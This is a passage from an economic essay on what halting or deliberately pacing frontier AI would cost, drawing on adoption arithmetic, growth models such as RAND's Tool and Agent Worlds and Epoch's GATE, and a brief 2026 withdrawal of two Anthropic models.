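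Those gains end once everyone has adopted the technology. If use rose by ten percentage points a year, it would go from 25% to 100% in seven and a half years, and each full year would free another 0.5% of working time. At 100%, the company or country would keep the 5% saving, but adoption could add nothing more. In practice, growth would probably fade earlier, because the last users are usually the hardest to persuade.

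A better model also becomes more valuable as use spreads. Doubling a model's reach saves an extra 1.25% of working time at 25% use, but an extra 5% at full use. The loss from a halt would therefore be small in the first years and larger later.

Companies could raise the ceiling by reorganizing, as factories did with unit drive. If they learned to save half the time on the same tasks instead of a quarter, the saving at full use would be 10%. Reorganizing could take many years, but the gains from it would also eventually run out. The example also treats use and reach as independent, although a better model usually attracts more users.

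### What the growth models add

The same limit appears in formal models of the economy. *Thoughts by a non-economist* sets out a simplified version of a model by the economist B. Jones. If people still have to do a share ρ of the work, and AI makes the rest λ times as productive, total productivity rises by a factor of

1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ) / λ)

In the example above, ρ is 0.8, so AI affects 20% of the work. Saving a quarter of the time on that work makes it 1.33 times as productive and cuts total working time by 5%, so the formula gives a gain of 5.3% at full use. If AI made that work ten times as productive, the gain would be 22%. Even if AI did it instantly and for free, the gain would be only 25%, because the other 80% would take as long as before.

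If the frontier halts, ρ stays fixed or nearly fixed. Cheaper inference and better scaffolds can still raise λ, but with less and less effect. The Gradient describes an economy of essay writing and building construction, in which making the writing 100 times as fast might only double the economy's size.

Published forecasts of growth from AI vary greatly. The first three figures below come from AI Frontiers, and the last two from *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report.

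| Forecast | Effect of AI on growth |
|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu | 0.71% higher productivity in total after ten years |
| OECD | Just over 0.5 percentage points a year |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years |
| RAND, AI as a tool | 0.2 percentage points a year |
| RAND, AI as an independent agent | A further 3.8 points a year on average, or 2.6 in the median simulation |

None of these forecasts assumes a halt, but the formula roughly shows which ones would need better models. The OECD's figure adds up to about 5% over a decade, close to what the frozen model in the example could deliver at full use. Goldman Sachs's adds up to about 16%. To reach that with the same 20% of work, everyone would have to use the model and it would have to make that work more than three times as productive. A model that can help with only a fifth of the work could not reach the RAND figure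 for agents.

Sytsma compares a "Tool World," where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World," where it can replace workers and researchers and copy itself. Tool World continues current AI development with powerful but narrow systems, so it is not quite a frozen frontier. Its slow growth is largely built into the model, because the number of people still limits how much research gets done, a limit that Agent World removes. In simulations starting in 2025, Agent World's economy is on average three to four times as large as Tool World's by 2045.

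A few extreme simulations pull up that average. At the median difference of 2.6 percentage points a year, Agent World would end up only about 1.7 times as large as Tool World. In roughly 2% of simulations, Tool World grows faster because the agents are inefficient and short of compute. The results depend most on how much compute each agent needs and how much the economy invests in compute. A hard limit on the supply of compute could therefore remove much of the benefit of agents even if developers knew how to build them.

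Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects compute to growth in more detail. The first part of its model turns investment into effective compute for training and running AI. The second turns training and inference compute into automation, including the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of AI labor available for each. The third calculates output, some of which the economy reinvests in AI. The model also makes it costly to expand chip supply and other capital quickly.

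This structure could represent a halt if the share of tasks AI can do were fixed while inference compute kept growing. AI labor would become more plentiful in the tasks it already does, and the remaining tasks would increasingly limit growth. An optional part of GATE lets investors revise their beliefs about how much automation more compute will produce, so it could also help researchers study how disappointing results affect investment.

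GATE is better suited to comparing such scenarios than to predicting growth. It solves for the investments an ideal planner would make, but real companies competing for customers might invest differently. It also assumes a fixed list of tasks and leaves out both limits on training data and any productivity growth that doesn't come from AI. If the frontier halted, leaving out that other productivity growth would make GATE's estimates of economic growth too low.

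### The withdrawal of June 2026

The closest thing to a real test of a halted frontier lasted less than three weeks. The US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, the company had disabled both models for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) dates the withdrawal to June 12 and the models' return to July 1.

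The episode shows that a business can lose a closed model overnight for reasons unrelated to technology or money. It could also help measure how much the best models are worth, because Anthropic could compare what the same customers did before, during and after the withdrawal. If they switched to its older models and finished as much work, the newest ones added little. If they put projects on hold or moved to a competitor, the newest models mattered more.

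Anthropic's public accounts are too coarse for outsiders to tell how much more the company would have earned if it hadn't lost the two models. Losing them clearly didn't cause a collapse, since revenue more than doubled in the second quarter even though the models were withdrawn for 19 of its 91 days. Growth slowed only in the third quarter, after the models had returned.

Even detailed records of the withdrawal would provide little evidence about a permanent halt. Customers could wait a few weeks for the models to come back, and OpenAI's and Google's best models were still available. No company had time to redesign its work around older models, and investors had no reason to think that progress had ended. A halt would prevent future improvements but, unlike the withdrawal, would not take away abilities that customers already had.

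### What pacing the frontier would cost

Some people want to slow frontier development on purpose, for example through the common limits Pachocki proposed. The benefits lost under such a policy depend on what it restricts. A limit on the largest training runs could still leave companies free to fine-tune existing models, build better scaffolds and make inference cheaper. A ban on all AI research would stop many of these gains too.

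Sytsma estimates the cost of a much stricter policy, doing without autonomous agents until 2045. To make up for the lost growth, the policy would have to bring other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on how much people dislike risk.

This is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate, because it assumes that developers solve the safety problems and that the economy adopts agents without major transition costs. The main reason for pacing is that developers might not solve those problems. If an AI disaster would cost the equivalent of ten years of GDP, giving up agents would break even if it reduced the probability of a disaster by 12 to 28 percentage points. People who think the risk is 1% would consider that a very bad trade-off, while those who think it is 50% might well accept it.

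A short pause would lose far less working time. Suppose a year of progress would raise the share of work AI can help with from 20% to 24%, and a pause delays this by a year. With the same time saving as before, the delay would lose 0.25% of a year's working time at 25% use and 0.75% at 75% use. A pause therefore loses less time while few people use AI for much of their work.

The loss would recur each year if the frontier stayed a year behind where it would have been. The frontier might catch up if researchers kept finding better methods during the pause and applied them all afterward. OpenAI's sudden progress in early 2026 may have come partly from such a backlog. But a count of working hours leaves out scientific discoveries, and a pause might delay a valuable drug. If clinical trials are the main holdup, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest, discovering drugs a year later could still delay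 each new treatment by a year, though faster trials might make up the time.

Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can give people valuable time to shape a technology's effects. They object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal, citing people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. They also criticize campaigners who rely mainly on slowing AI progress to keep society safe, and would put more effort into helping institutions withstand harm that AI might do.
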